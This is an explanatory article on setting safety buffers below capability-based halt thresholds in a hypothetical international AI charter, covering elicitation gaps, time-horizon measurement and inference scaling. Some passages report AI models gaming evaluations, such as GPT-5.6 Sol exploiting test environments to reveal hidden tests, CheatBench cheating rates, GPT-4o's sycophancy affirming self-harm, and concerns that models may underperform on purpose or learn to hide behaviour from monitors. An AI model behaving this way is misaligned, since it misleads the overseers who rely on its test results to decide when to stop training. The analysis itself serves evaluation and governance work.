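# Safety buffers below AI halt thresholds when capability tests are incomplete

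## What are a halt threshold, a capability test and a safety buffer?

A halt threshold is a test result at which the developers of an AI model must stop training it. The models at issue are large, general-purpose systems like those behind chatbots and coding agents. Developers train them by adjusting billions of numerical parameters, called weights, over weeks or months of computation on text, code and other data. More training usually makes a model more capable, and some capabilities could do great harm, such as breaking into computer networks or guiding a novice through work on a dangerous pathogen. Developers can't identify these capabilities by inspecting the weights, so they have to test for them. In practice, a rule to stop at a certain level of capability therefore becomes a rule to stop at a certain test result.

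A test result can understate what a model can do, because the score depends on how well the tester got the model to perform. People who work on the same model later, with better prompts or a larger budget, often get higher scores. One remedy is to act at a result some way below the level that causes concern, much as engineers rate a bridge for less than the load that would break it. The safety buffer is the distance between that level and the result at which action first becomes compulsory. Choosing a buffer is harder in an international project, because several governments would have to agree on a number in advance and then obey it when at least one of them would rather go on.

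### From a task set to a score

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, usually by scoring it on a set of tasks. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), an introduction from a Washington policy institute, describes dangerous capabilities using a "gate", the point at which a specified harm becomes feasible for a specified actor, and a "ladder", the money, skill and equipment that actor can use to reach it. A model matters to the extent that it supplies whatever the actor lacks. Testers who follow this scheme start with a harm and an actor, such as a small criminal group that wants to shut down a hospital's computers, and work out which step the group cannot manage alone. They write tasks that stand in for that step, such as finding and using a flaw in a copy of a hospital network, and give each task a check for whether the model succeeded. They run the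 model on every task several times, because its answers vary, and combine the results into a score.

An accurate score on test tasks can still be a misleading guide to harm. CSIS cites a biology study in which people without expertise who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, in which models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed the multistage laboratory work. A charter that based its danger line on the written protocols would set it in a very different place from one that used the laboratory results.

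The tester can also vary four things that affect the score on a given task set. The first is the prompt, which is the instruction the model receives, with any examples and advice the tester adds. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) points out that changes to the prompt alone can shift results a good deal. The second is the scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a way to act in steps. A model without a scaffold can only describe a network attack, but a scaffold lets it type commands, read the replies and try again. The third is inference compute, the computation the model uses while it works, often counted in tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes. The tester can raise it by allowing longer reasoning, or more attempts from which to pick the best. The fourth is extra training, in which the tester adjusts the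 weights further on similar tasks, or trains away the model's habit of refusing dangerous requests.

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can by these means. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a test produced and the score that better elicitation of the same model would produce. Extra training changes the weights, so the result is not quite the same model. Whether a charter should count extra training depends on who might get hold of the weights. A thief, or a member state that left with a copy, could do that training, so a charter that ignored it would underestimate the capability it meant to control. Next year's scaffold may also beat the best one available today, so a charter would have to set the period over which better elicitation counts.

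### A hypothetical charter

Suppose several states pool their chips and researchers in one joint laboratory. Scholefield and colleagues describe several proposals for an international body with sole permission to develop the most powerful models, including Tolga Bilge's Joint AI Safety Laboratory and Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's Multinational AGI Consortium. The central rule of the imagined laboratory's charter is that training stops if a model reaches the danger line, the level of real capability that the project must not pass unprepared. Inspectors test each model at fixed points during training. After a halt, training resumes when the member states agree that the safeguards are good enough.

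The states express the danger line as a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. To find it, testers time skilled people on each task, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve for the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours. A common form is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

where H is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H the chance is one half, whatever the value of β. With β at 1, a model whose horizon is 40 hours succeeds on 80% of ten-hour tasks and still on 20% of 160-hour tasks. That last figure is easy to overlook. Five independent attempts at one chance in five give about a two-in-three chance of at least one success, though repeated attempts by one model are rarely quite independent. For harms that an attacker can retry cheaply,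 a 50% horizon is a rather lenient yardstick.

In this example, the danger line is 160 hours, about a month of full-time work by one skilled person. This figure and the others in the example are invented. The example uses a single line for simplicity. According to CSIS, the same model creates very different risks for a novice, a trained expert and a state programme, so a real charter might need separate lines for cyberattacks, biology and AI research.

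The natural unit of distance on this scale is the doubling, so 40 hours is two doublings below 160. CSIS cites a May 2026 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that the length of cyber tasks frontier models can complete on their own had been doubling every few months. If task length for the joint laboratory's models doubled every four months, a buffer of two doublings would equal about eight months of progress. However, the trend compares successive models, and capability might rise faster or slower within a single training run, between two of the inspectors' visits.

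### Two ways to build in the buffer

Without a buffer, training would halt only when a model's measured score reached 160 hours. A model that could manage 180-hour tasks but scored 60 because the testers' scaffold was poor would continue training, and nobody would notice. The drafters can guard against this in two ways, and the difference between them matters throughout the debate about buffers.

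In an early-halt design, the charter places the halt threshold itself below the danger line. Training stops at a measured 40 hours, full stop. In a warning design, the halt threshold stays at 160 hours and the charter adds a warning threshold at 40, a lower result that requires some action short of a halt, such as a harder round of testing or notice to all the member states. Both designs have the same buffer, two doublings, because the buffer runs from the danger line to the result at which the charter first requires anything. They differ in what the buffer buys. Five imaginary models show how:

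| Measured horizon | Real horizon | Early-halt design | Warning design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 hours | 35 hours | No action, rightly | No action, rightly |
| 50 hours | 70 hours | False halt | False alarm; training continues |
| 60 hours | 180 hours | Training stops, rightly | Warning duties; training continues unless they turn up more |
| 30 hours | 180 hours | Missed crossing | Missed crossing |
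| 165 hours | 190 hours | Training stops, rightly | Training stops, rightly |

A missed crossing occurs when a model at or past the danger line gets a test result that triggers nothing. A false alarm occurs when a model still below the line sets off a trigger, and it is a false halt if that trigger stops training. The rows are calculated from the formula real horizon = measured horizon × g, where g is the elicitation gap expressed as a ratio. Both designs miss a model at the 160-hour danger line only if its measured horizon is under 40 hours, which requires g to be more than 160/40, or 4. If g is typically 1.5, the 40-hour trigger goes off at a real horizon of 60 hours, well below the danger line.

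The 60-hour model with a real horizon of 180 hours shows how the designs differ. An early halt protects the states from it even if they never learn that it is dangerous. A warning protects them only if someone does the extra testing properly while training continues, and the testing finds the danger. But an early halt stops the project over the 50-hour model, which was not dangerous. Drafters could also combine the designs, with a warning at 40 hours and a halt at 80.

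### What exists

Most proposals for international agreements use a limit on training compute as the trigger, rather than test scores. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and found suggested limits from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, and compute depends on chips from a concentrated supply chain, which inspectors can find and count. But compute is only a rough proxy for capability. Better algorithms need less compute to reach the same ability, so a fixed limit allows more capable models over time. The drafters therefore provide for revising the limit, yearly in one case, and another view is that this should happen every couple of months.

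Scholefield and colleagues' own proposal, a conditional AI safety treaty, combines a compute threshold with examination of the model. Development above the threshold would require rigorous audits of the models, information security and the developer's internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up to test models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. In the imagined charter, by contrast, crossing a numerical threshold stops training whether or not anyone finds the risk unacceptable at the time. The treaty is more flexible, but it leaves the institutes to make the hardest decision, whether to stop a project, under pressure and without a line agreed beforehand.

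Scholefield and colleagues report that evaluations are widely seen as an immature science, and quote the UK institute's statement that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. They also describe a disagreement that matters a great deal for any halt rule. Luca Righetti holds that a model that fails a dangerous-capability test is probably safe in that respect, but that one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. He wants tests realistic enough that a pass would persuade policymakers to act. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to give affirmative evidence of safety. Righetti's inference from a failed test holds only if the testers drew out most of what the model could do, and a buffer allows for the possibility that they did not.

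Some proposals come closer to a capability trigger. Scholefield and colleagues note that Duncan Cass-Beggs and co-authors would prohibit development above an "unacceptable risk" threshold until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist. They also note that the campaign group PauseAI would set its threshold at expected capabilities beyond those of GPT-4, though it admits that capabilities are hard to predict. More recent drafting still relies on compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap training compute, measured in FLOP, track AI chips and prohibit some research. Scher and colleagues say the political will for this does not yet exist.

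As of December 2026, no publicly reported international agreement requires a state or company to stop training when a model reaches a set level of capability.

The nearest thing to a halt threshold between governments is the arrangement that the United States and China announced in late September 2026. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the new forum would meet by November. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) The two governments' texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits and for a channel to communicate about incidents. The channel needs a threshold of a kind, because the two governments would have to agree on when to notify each other. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*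 reports that Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, made this point and suggested an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites as a likely trigger. That trigger is an event that has already happened, whereas a halt threshold has to catch the ability before anyone uses it.

Later meetings added little on this point. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. This is the most relevant item on the agenda because a shared threshold would require shared test methods, but it is far from an agreed number. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November (the date is from Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026) and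 agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement after the talks included this agreement, and Trump has declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Il Giornale's opinion column *Il freno d'emergenza dell'Ia* reports that he spoke soon afterwards of "common guardrails" with China.

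Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of this. The commitments don't specify a capability level or require companies to stop training. The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets up no common auditor or single testing method. Without these, two companies' scores would not be comparable.

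METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve AI company policies published as of December 2025. Nine had capability thresholds, and eight had conditions for halting development if a dangerous capability emerged before its safeguards were ready. Seven dealt with full elicitation, which means drawing out all of a model's capabilities during testing. Each company sets its own thresholds and may change them, and this is where a charter among states would differ most.

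By the end of November 2026, two of the leading developers were asking for something closer to a common rule. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called a general halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), but he proposed US legislation that would amount to a halt threshold for one country. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), it would let the authorities stop the training or deployment of a model that reaches a given capability level without matching safeguards. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes shared standards under which developers could pass successive capability thresholds only after showing that their safeguards suffice.

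Unlike a time horizon, OpenAI's suggested yardstick would rest mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. A tester computes perplexity directly from the model's predictions, with no scaffold and hardly any prompt, so a poor tester has much less to get wrong. For the same reason, perplexity doesn't measure what a good scaffold would add, and it is only distantly related to any particular harm. OpenAI gives no value for the first threshold.

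## Is a test score a lower bound on what a model can do?

Drafters who build a buffer into a charter assume that a model can do at least what it did in the test, and probably more, so they need to worry only about models that are more capable than their scores suggest. People who test AI models often express this assumption by calling a score a lower bound on capability. The argument for it is mostly sound, but it proves less than drafters need.

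### Why a failed test proves little

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give the usual argument that a test score is a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, even if it fails later. A failure shows only that the model did not get in on that attempt, with that prompt, scaffold and token budget. To establish that the model can't break in at all, the tester would have to show that it fails with every other prompt, scaffold, budget and course of extra training. Nobody can finish that search, because a prompt can be any text and some of the scaffolds that will matter don't exist yet. Barnett and Thiergart add that testers have no principled way to tell when they have got the best out of a model, so they don't know how much of the search is left.

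A little notation shows how far this goes. Write s(e) for the score a model really earns under one method of elicitation e, meaning one combination of prompt, scaffold, budget and training. Write s* for the highest such score over all possible methods. Then

s(e) ≤ s* for every e

simply because s* is the maximum. The elicitation gap, s* − s(e), can be zero but never negative. Even a model that recognised the test and did badly on purpose, a possibility Barnett and Thiergart take seriously, would only widen the gap. So the claim is close to a theorem. But it concerns s(e), the score that a perfect measurement would give. Inspectors only ever have an estimate of s(e), and the estimate can be too high.

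How much of the gap between a test score and what a model can do a charter should account for depends on the harm. If the worry is misuse by people, methods that no attacker could find or afford don't matter, so testers can rely on their results if they are better at elicitation than the attackers. Barnett and Thiergart think this is possible in principle but not with current tests, and they doubt that testers could match a state's specialists. If the worry is a model acting on its own, testers can't make this comparison, because the model might use abilities that no human has elicited.

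The argument has since become widely accepted. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, including staff of leading developers and government safety institutes. It states that the worst behaviour testers find "can only serve as a lower bound" on the worst harm a model could do, and that current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability. One of its examples is OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o in 2025, which missed the model's sycophancy, or habit of telling users what they want to hear. This habit led the model to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm.

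The same chapter of the Consensus reports that people game benchmark tests and that AI agents are consistently less reliable on real tasks than their benchmark results suggest. Lower reliability is consistent with the lower-bound claim, which concerns the best a model can do rather than what it usually does. A thief who can pay for a thousand attempts cares about the model's best performance, while a laboratory that hopes to hand its research over to a model cares more about its usual performance. A charter with danger lines for both cyberattacks and AI research would have to decide, for each line, whether the score should estimate best or usual performance.

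### Scores that are too high

The most familiar reason for an inflated score is that the model has seen the answers. Developers train on much of the public internet, which can include test questions and their solutions. A model that reproduces a solution from memory gets the same mark as one that works it out. If a model could solve 40 of 100 tasks without having seen the answers, but remembered the answers to a random 15, it would score about 49. A few leaked long tasks would distort a time horizon more, because a suite has few long tasks and the fitted curve depends heavily on them.

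Errors in the tasks can also distort the score. For example, an automatic checker that accepts a broken solution raises it. Time horizons can also be wrong because of errors in the human times, which METR treats as exact, using the average over the people who succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis with the uncertainty included. It deserves some caution because it is a pseudonymous forum post and an AI wrote nearly all of its code. It estimates that if the human times were all off in one direction by about as much as people typically differ from each other, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

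A charter depends on the level as well as the trend. An error of a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, more than half of the imagined charter's two-doubling buffer. With that error alone, the true value behind a measured 40 hours could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

Doublings also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the horizons on 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rises. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Outside that range the relation is close to a straight line, which supports counting a buffer in doublings, provided that the line continues out to 40 and 160 hours. Fithian recommends reading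 horizons together with diagnostic plots, especially as test suites grow to include longer tasks.

Luck can also make a score overstate what a model can do, and diligent elicitation can make this worse. If a model's true success rate on a suite of 20 tasks is 50% whichever prompt the tester uses, any one run has about a 6% chance of 14 or more successes. A tester who tries ten prompts and keeps the best run has about a 45% chance of reporting a success rate of 70% or more, if the runs are independent. So the search that is supposed to close the elicitation gap also pushes the estimate upwards. The tester can easily correct for this by running the best prompt again on tasks that played no part in choosing it.

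### GPT-5.6 Sol and the counting of cheats

Cheating is harder to correct for, as METR found in June 2026 when it tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. METR detected more of it in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had run on the same scaffold. In some intermediate submissions, the model included exploits that revealed a task's hidden tests, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

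The horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts. The last column shows the result under the imagined charter, which sets its first trigger at 40 hours and its danger line at 160.

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | Result under the imagined charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No action |
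| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | First trigger |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Past the danger line |

METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement, but the usual rule comes closest to giving a lower bound. It counts every task the model cheated on as one it could not have solved honestly. Nobody has shown this, so the rule errs on the low side. Even then, the lower bound is nearer to 5 hours than to 11.3, because the data are compatible with values as low as 5 hours.

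Excluding the cheating attempts assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the others. It also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Counting the cheating attempts as successes gives a lower bound on the model's ability to pass by any means, but little evidence about whether it can do a month of software engineering. Extracting hidden tests from a grading system is a minor form of hacking, so an inspector worried about cyberattacks should record such attempts as evidence of that ability, however they are counted in the time horizon.

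The 270-hour figure is also weak because any horizon much longer than a day is an extrapolation. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the suite as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. Take the curve from the previous section with β at 1, and suppose that the longest tasks take 24 hours. A model with a 160-hour horizon would succeed on 87% of them, and one with a 270-hour horizon on 92%. A suite with only a handful of such tasks can't detect a difference of one task in twenty. A charter with a danger line at 160 hours would need tasks of roughly that length, with people paid to spend a month on each.

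METR instead judged GPT-5.6 Sol from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend in capabilities. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research. This seems a reasonable way to judge one commercial model, but it would be an awkward basis for an international inspection. The inspectors would be relying on figures from the laboratory under inspection, and on a trend that is no help in assessing a model that departs from it.

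GPT-5.6 Sol is an extreme case, but other models cheat too. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports results from CheatBench, a benchmark that the nonprofit Center for AI Safety built to measure how often models take illegitimate shortcuts. The rates run from 11% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 75% for Gemini and DeepSeek and 78% for Grok. If inspectors counted every pass as a success, they would overstate the abilities of some laboratories' models far more than those of others, and the member states would soon notice. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on the benchmark, said that a plain instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating. METR likewise thinks that scaffold prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats.

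METR's usual rule removes only the cheats that testers catch. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning. The review detected many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. This check works only as long as models reveal what they are doing. Mazeika thinks that training may inadvertently teach models to evade monitors, and METR worries that future models could show fewer bad tendencies because they have learned to hide them. Undetected cheating would turn a supposed lower bound into an overestimate, and the score would not show it.

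### From a score to a danger

Even if a score has none of these faults, connecting it to the harm a charter exists to prevent takes a separate argument. *FUSE* (2026), a proposed framework for testing dangerous capabilities, separately measures a model's knowledge of hazardous subjects, its resistance to repeated attempts to extract that knowledge, and the harmfulness of the answers it does give. A model may know hazardous facts and still refuse to share them, so knowledge alone overstates the risk. Looking only at refusals understates it, because a model that refuses most requests may still give usable help on the few it answers. *FUSE* does not combine its measures into one number, which makes a single threshold harder to write. Refusals should probably count for little in a charter that has to account for stolen weights.

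Biology offers the most direct evidence on whether high test scores translate into practical ability. Models outperform experts on some written tests of laboratory knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the trial that CSIS cites, tested whether this helps novices in the laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups: 77 had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off, and 76 had the internet without AI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks, in order, were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

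Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This is only weak reassurance, because the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the much lower rates they saw, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Their confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of completion to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

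Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. Of the participants with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of the usual standard of significance. The model users were also ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps. Because the main analysis had too few completions, Hong and colleagues added a pooled analysis, in which they estimated a gain of about 1.4-fold on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

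Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between results on the written tests and results at the bench, and think both may be true. The first is that experts write the test questions in technical language and can spot a wrong answer, which a novice often can't. The models frequently gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents. The second is that the participants may not have elicited everything the models could do. Total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, and 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image. More use did not go with more success, though, so extra practice of the same kind might not have helped.

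The benchmarks may therefore overstate how much a model helps an untrained person, while the trial may understate how much it would help a better-prepared one. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. The result was also out of date when the paper appeared in February 2026, because developers had already moved on to stronger models. If a charter's drafters had used the trial to raise their biology line, they would have been treating a failure to find a capability as evidence that the model lacks it, an inference that Barnett and Thiergart's argument rules out.

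A similar gap has appeared in software and AI research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by October its agents were completing an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. So a 50% horizon on OpenAI's everyday work would be about three hours or a little less, well under the 11.3 hours that METR got for GPT-5.6 Sol under its strictest count. Success also varied widely by type of work, at 79% for jobs that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% for those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

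Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from figures like these that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do. He says benchmark designers favour clear-cut problems over messy real work because they need tasks that a machine can mark. METR has moved some way towards this view. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR cautioned that an index of easily checked tasks may exaggerate real gains, in its November study of progress at Anthropic.

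METR has also begun to test messier work, as reported in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, describes one task in which models had to design new AI evaluations and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

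Naam's comparison also has a weakness. OpenAI's figures come from ordinary use, in which staff assign whatever tasks they like in their own words, and nobody searched for the best scaffold or prompt. In the notation above, a success rate from daily work is s(e) for a rather casual e, so the lower-bound argument applies to it too. The rate is good evidence of how much research a laboratory now gets out of its models, which is roughly what a threshold for runaway AI research should track, but it is poor evidence of what a determined attacker could get out of the same weights.

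### What a clean score supports

A clean test gives a lower bound on how well a model can perform on that kind of task under the same conditions. A test is clean only if the model had not seen the tasks and someone has checked its successes for cheating. The bound is the lower end of the uncertainty interval from a fresh run. Treating it as a lower bound on real-world danger requires a further argument that the tasks resemble the step an attacker can't manage alone, and that the attacker could use the model about as well as the testers did. In biology, that argument would also have to account for the laboratory skills that most novices in the trial lacked, with or without a model.

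The examples in the previous section assumed that g, the ratio of the real horizon to the measured one, was more than 1, but cheating can make it less than 1. If GPT-5.6 Sol's real horizon was 11.3 hours and inspectors counted its cheats as successes, g would be about 0.04, and a lower trigger would only make a needless halt more likely. If the real horizon was 71 hours and they counted the cheats as failures, g would be about 6.3, above the ratio of 4 at which the 40-hour trigger starts to miss models at the danger line. How inspectors count cheats can by itself cause a larger error than a buffer of two doublings covers, so the charter would have to define success before any inspector runs a test.

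## How much has later work raised measured capability?

The width of buffer needed depends on g, the ratio of a model's real horizon to its measured one. Testers can't observe the real horizon, but they can test one model with two elicitation methods and compare the scores. If the second score is higher and both tests were clean, the first test had an elicitation gap at least as large as the difference. In such comparisons, results have ranged from no detectable gain to a sevenfold rise in time horizon. Much of the variation comes from how good the first test was.

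### Two early estimates

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* summarises a 2023 review, by this research institute and several partners, of techniques that improve a model after its main training run. The reviewers covered tools, prompts, scaffolds, better data for extra training, and methods that generate several answers and pick one. To compare them, they defined the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the technique. If B(C) is the benchmark score of a model trained with compute C, and a technique raises that score to B*, the gain is

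C′ / C, where B(C′) = B*

Suppose a model scores 40% on its own and 55% with a web browser. If it would need five times as much training compute to reach 55% without the browser, the browser has a compute-equivalent gain of 5.

Epoch AI estimates that some single techniques improve a model's performance as much as 5 to 20 times the training compute would. The typical range in the survey was 5 to 30 times on relevant benchmarks. Applying a technique always took less than 10% of the original training compute, and often less than 0.1%. Most techniques didn't raise the cost of running the model, though a few raised it by up to about 100 times. These gains are a concern for a treaty that caps training compute, because a technique worth a factor of ten would make a model trained on 10^24 FLOP score like one trained on 10^25. Epoch AI concluded that safety policies should include a "safety buffer"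 for such improvements.

These gains don't convert directly into a buffer for the imagined charter, which counts in doublings of time horizon. Each gain also applies to a particular benchmark, so a technique that gives a 20-fold gain on mathematics problems might give none on hacking. Drafters can't safely multiply the gains from two techniques, because both may fix the same failures. Developers also now build tool use and step-by-step reasoning into their models, so current scores already include some of the gains a tester could have added in 2023.

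In 2024 METR measured the gains from later work on one family of models, using 195 fairly easy tasks such as setting up a web server, repairing a faulty machine and answering questions with a browser. With METR's simplest scaffold and a prompt containing an example, the version of GPT-4 that came straight from its main training run succeeded on 5% of the tasks. The version that OpenAI released in June 2023, after further training to follow instructions, succeeded on 30% with the same scaffold. METR then added better tools and prompts, had the model propose eight actions at every step, and used a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, to choose among them. These changes raised the score to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

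The curve from the first section gives a rough translation into horizons. Rearranged, it becomes

p / (1 − p) = (H/t)^β

so, for tasks of a fixed length and with β at 1, the horizon rises in proportion to the odds of success. By that measure OpenAI's further training multiplied GPT-4's horizon by about 8, and METR's scaffolds multiplied it by about 1.4. The translation is crude, because METR's tasks were not all the same length, but it puts the two steps on either side of 4, the ratio at which a 40-hour trigger starts to miss models at the 160-hour danger line.

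METR gave reasons why its estimates might be too high or too low. It had spent only a day or two on prompts for the untuned model, so 5% was probably too low. It had also chosen tasks it expected to be neither too easy nor too hard for these agents, which exaggerates the differences between them. In the other direction, few of the tasks resembled dangerous ones, and METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's public service, without access to the weights. It expected substantial room for improvement to remain.

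The 5% figure matters more to the imagined charter than to a company about to release a finished product. The charter's inspectors might visit during training and find a model as undeveloped as METR's untuned GPT-4. If they tested it as it was, they would measure only a small fraction of the capability that a few rounds of ordinary product work could bring out. They would have to do that work themselves on each model they tested, or apply a much wider buffer to unfinished models.

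### Larger token budgets

The largest recent gains in measured capability found outside the AI laboratories have come from letting models work for longer. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by the UK AI Security Institute and the security company Irregular, reported in March 2026 that testers need large token budgets to see what recent models can do in cyberattacks. In June 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, extended this work to other fields, using seven benchmarks and token budgets 10 to 1,000 times the usual size.

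McFadyen and colleagues' main experiment covered five benchmarks outside cybersecurity and six models, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI. Every model used the same plain scaffold. When a run grew long, the model summarised its earlier work and continued from the summary. Models could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half the runs, the model learned whether each answer was right, and in the other half it got only an acknowledgement. A separate model ended any run that produced three near-identical answers in a row. A run counted as a success if any of its answers was right.

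| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) | Where the curves flattened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 932,000 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | All six models still rising |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 473,000 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | Mixed, with no clear pattern |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | Two oldest models flattened early; later ones mostly still rising |
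| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | Mostly between the usual and the largest budget |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | All six within the usual budget |

The software gains look tiny partly because McFadyen and colleagues measured them from the largest published budget, which was already generous. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a follow-up to their study, starts from a lower budget and reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25%. A published gain is therefore hard to interpret without its starting budget.

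"Flattened" also has a particular meaning here. McFadyen and colleagues took the gain over the last doubling of the budget and scaled it to a tenfold increase:

r = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log10(2)

where y is the score and the cap is the largest budget. They called a curve flat if r was under one percentage point. A model that gained 0.2 points in the last doubling has an r of about 0.7 and counts as flat, while one that gained 0.4 points has an r of about 1.3 and counts as rising. So "still rising" can describe a slow climb.

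The two cybersecurity benchmarks reused AISI's earlier data, with different models. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, which are hacking puzzles with a hidden string to find, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. The other benchmark, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, levelled off, probably because it could do little more, while Mythos Preview, the newest, levelled off after completing most of the steps. An inspector who checked only for a flat curve would not have distinguished these two cases.

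Newer models generally gained more from large budgets. They solved tasks that their predecessors could not solve on any budget, and they solved difficult tasks more reliably. However, they tended to gain less from many short attempts. McFadyen and colleagues split a fixed budget into ten separate runs and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, this raised the average success rate from 42% to 61%, and on HealthBench from 50% to 78%, although longer runs had added almost nothing there. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. The method that worked best on older models may therefore not get the most out of newer ones.

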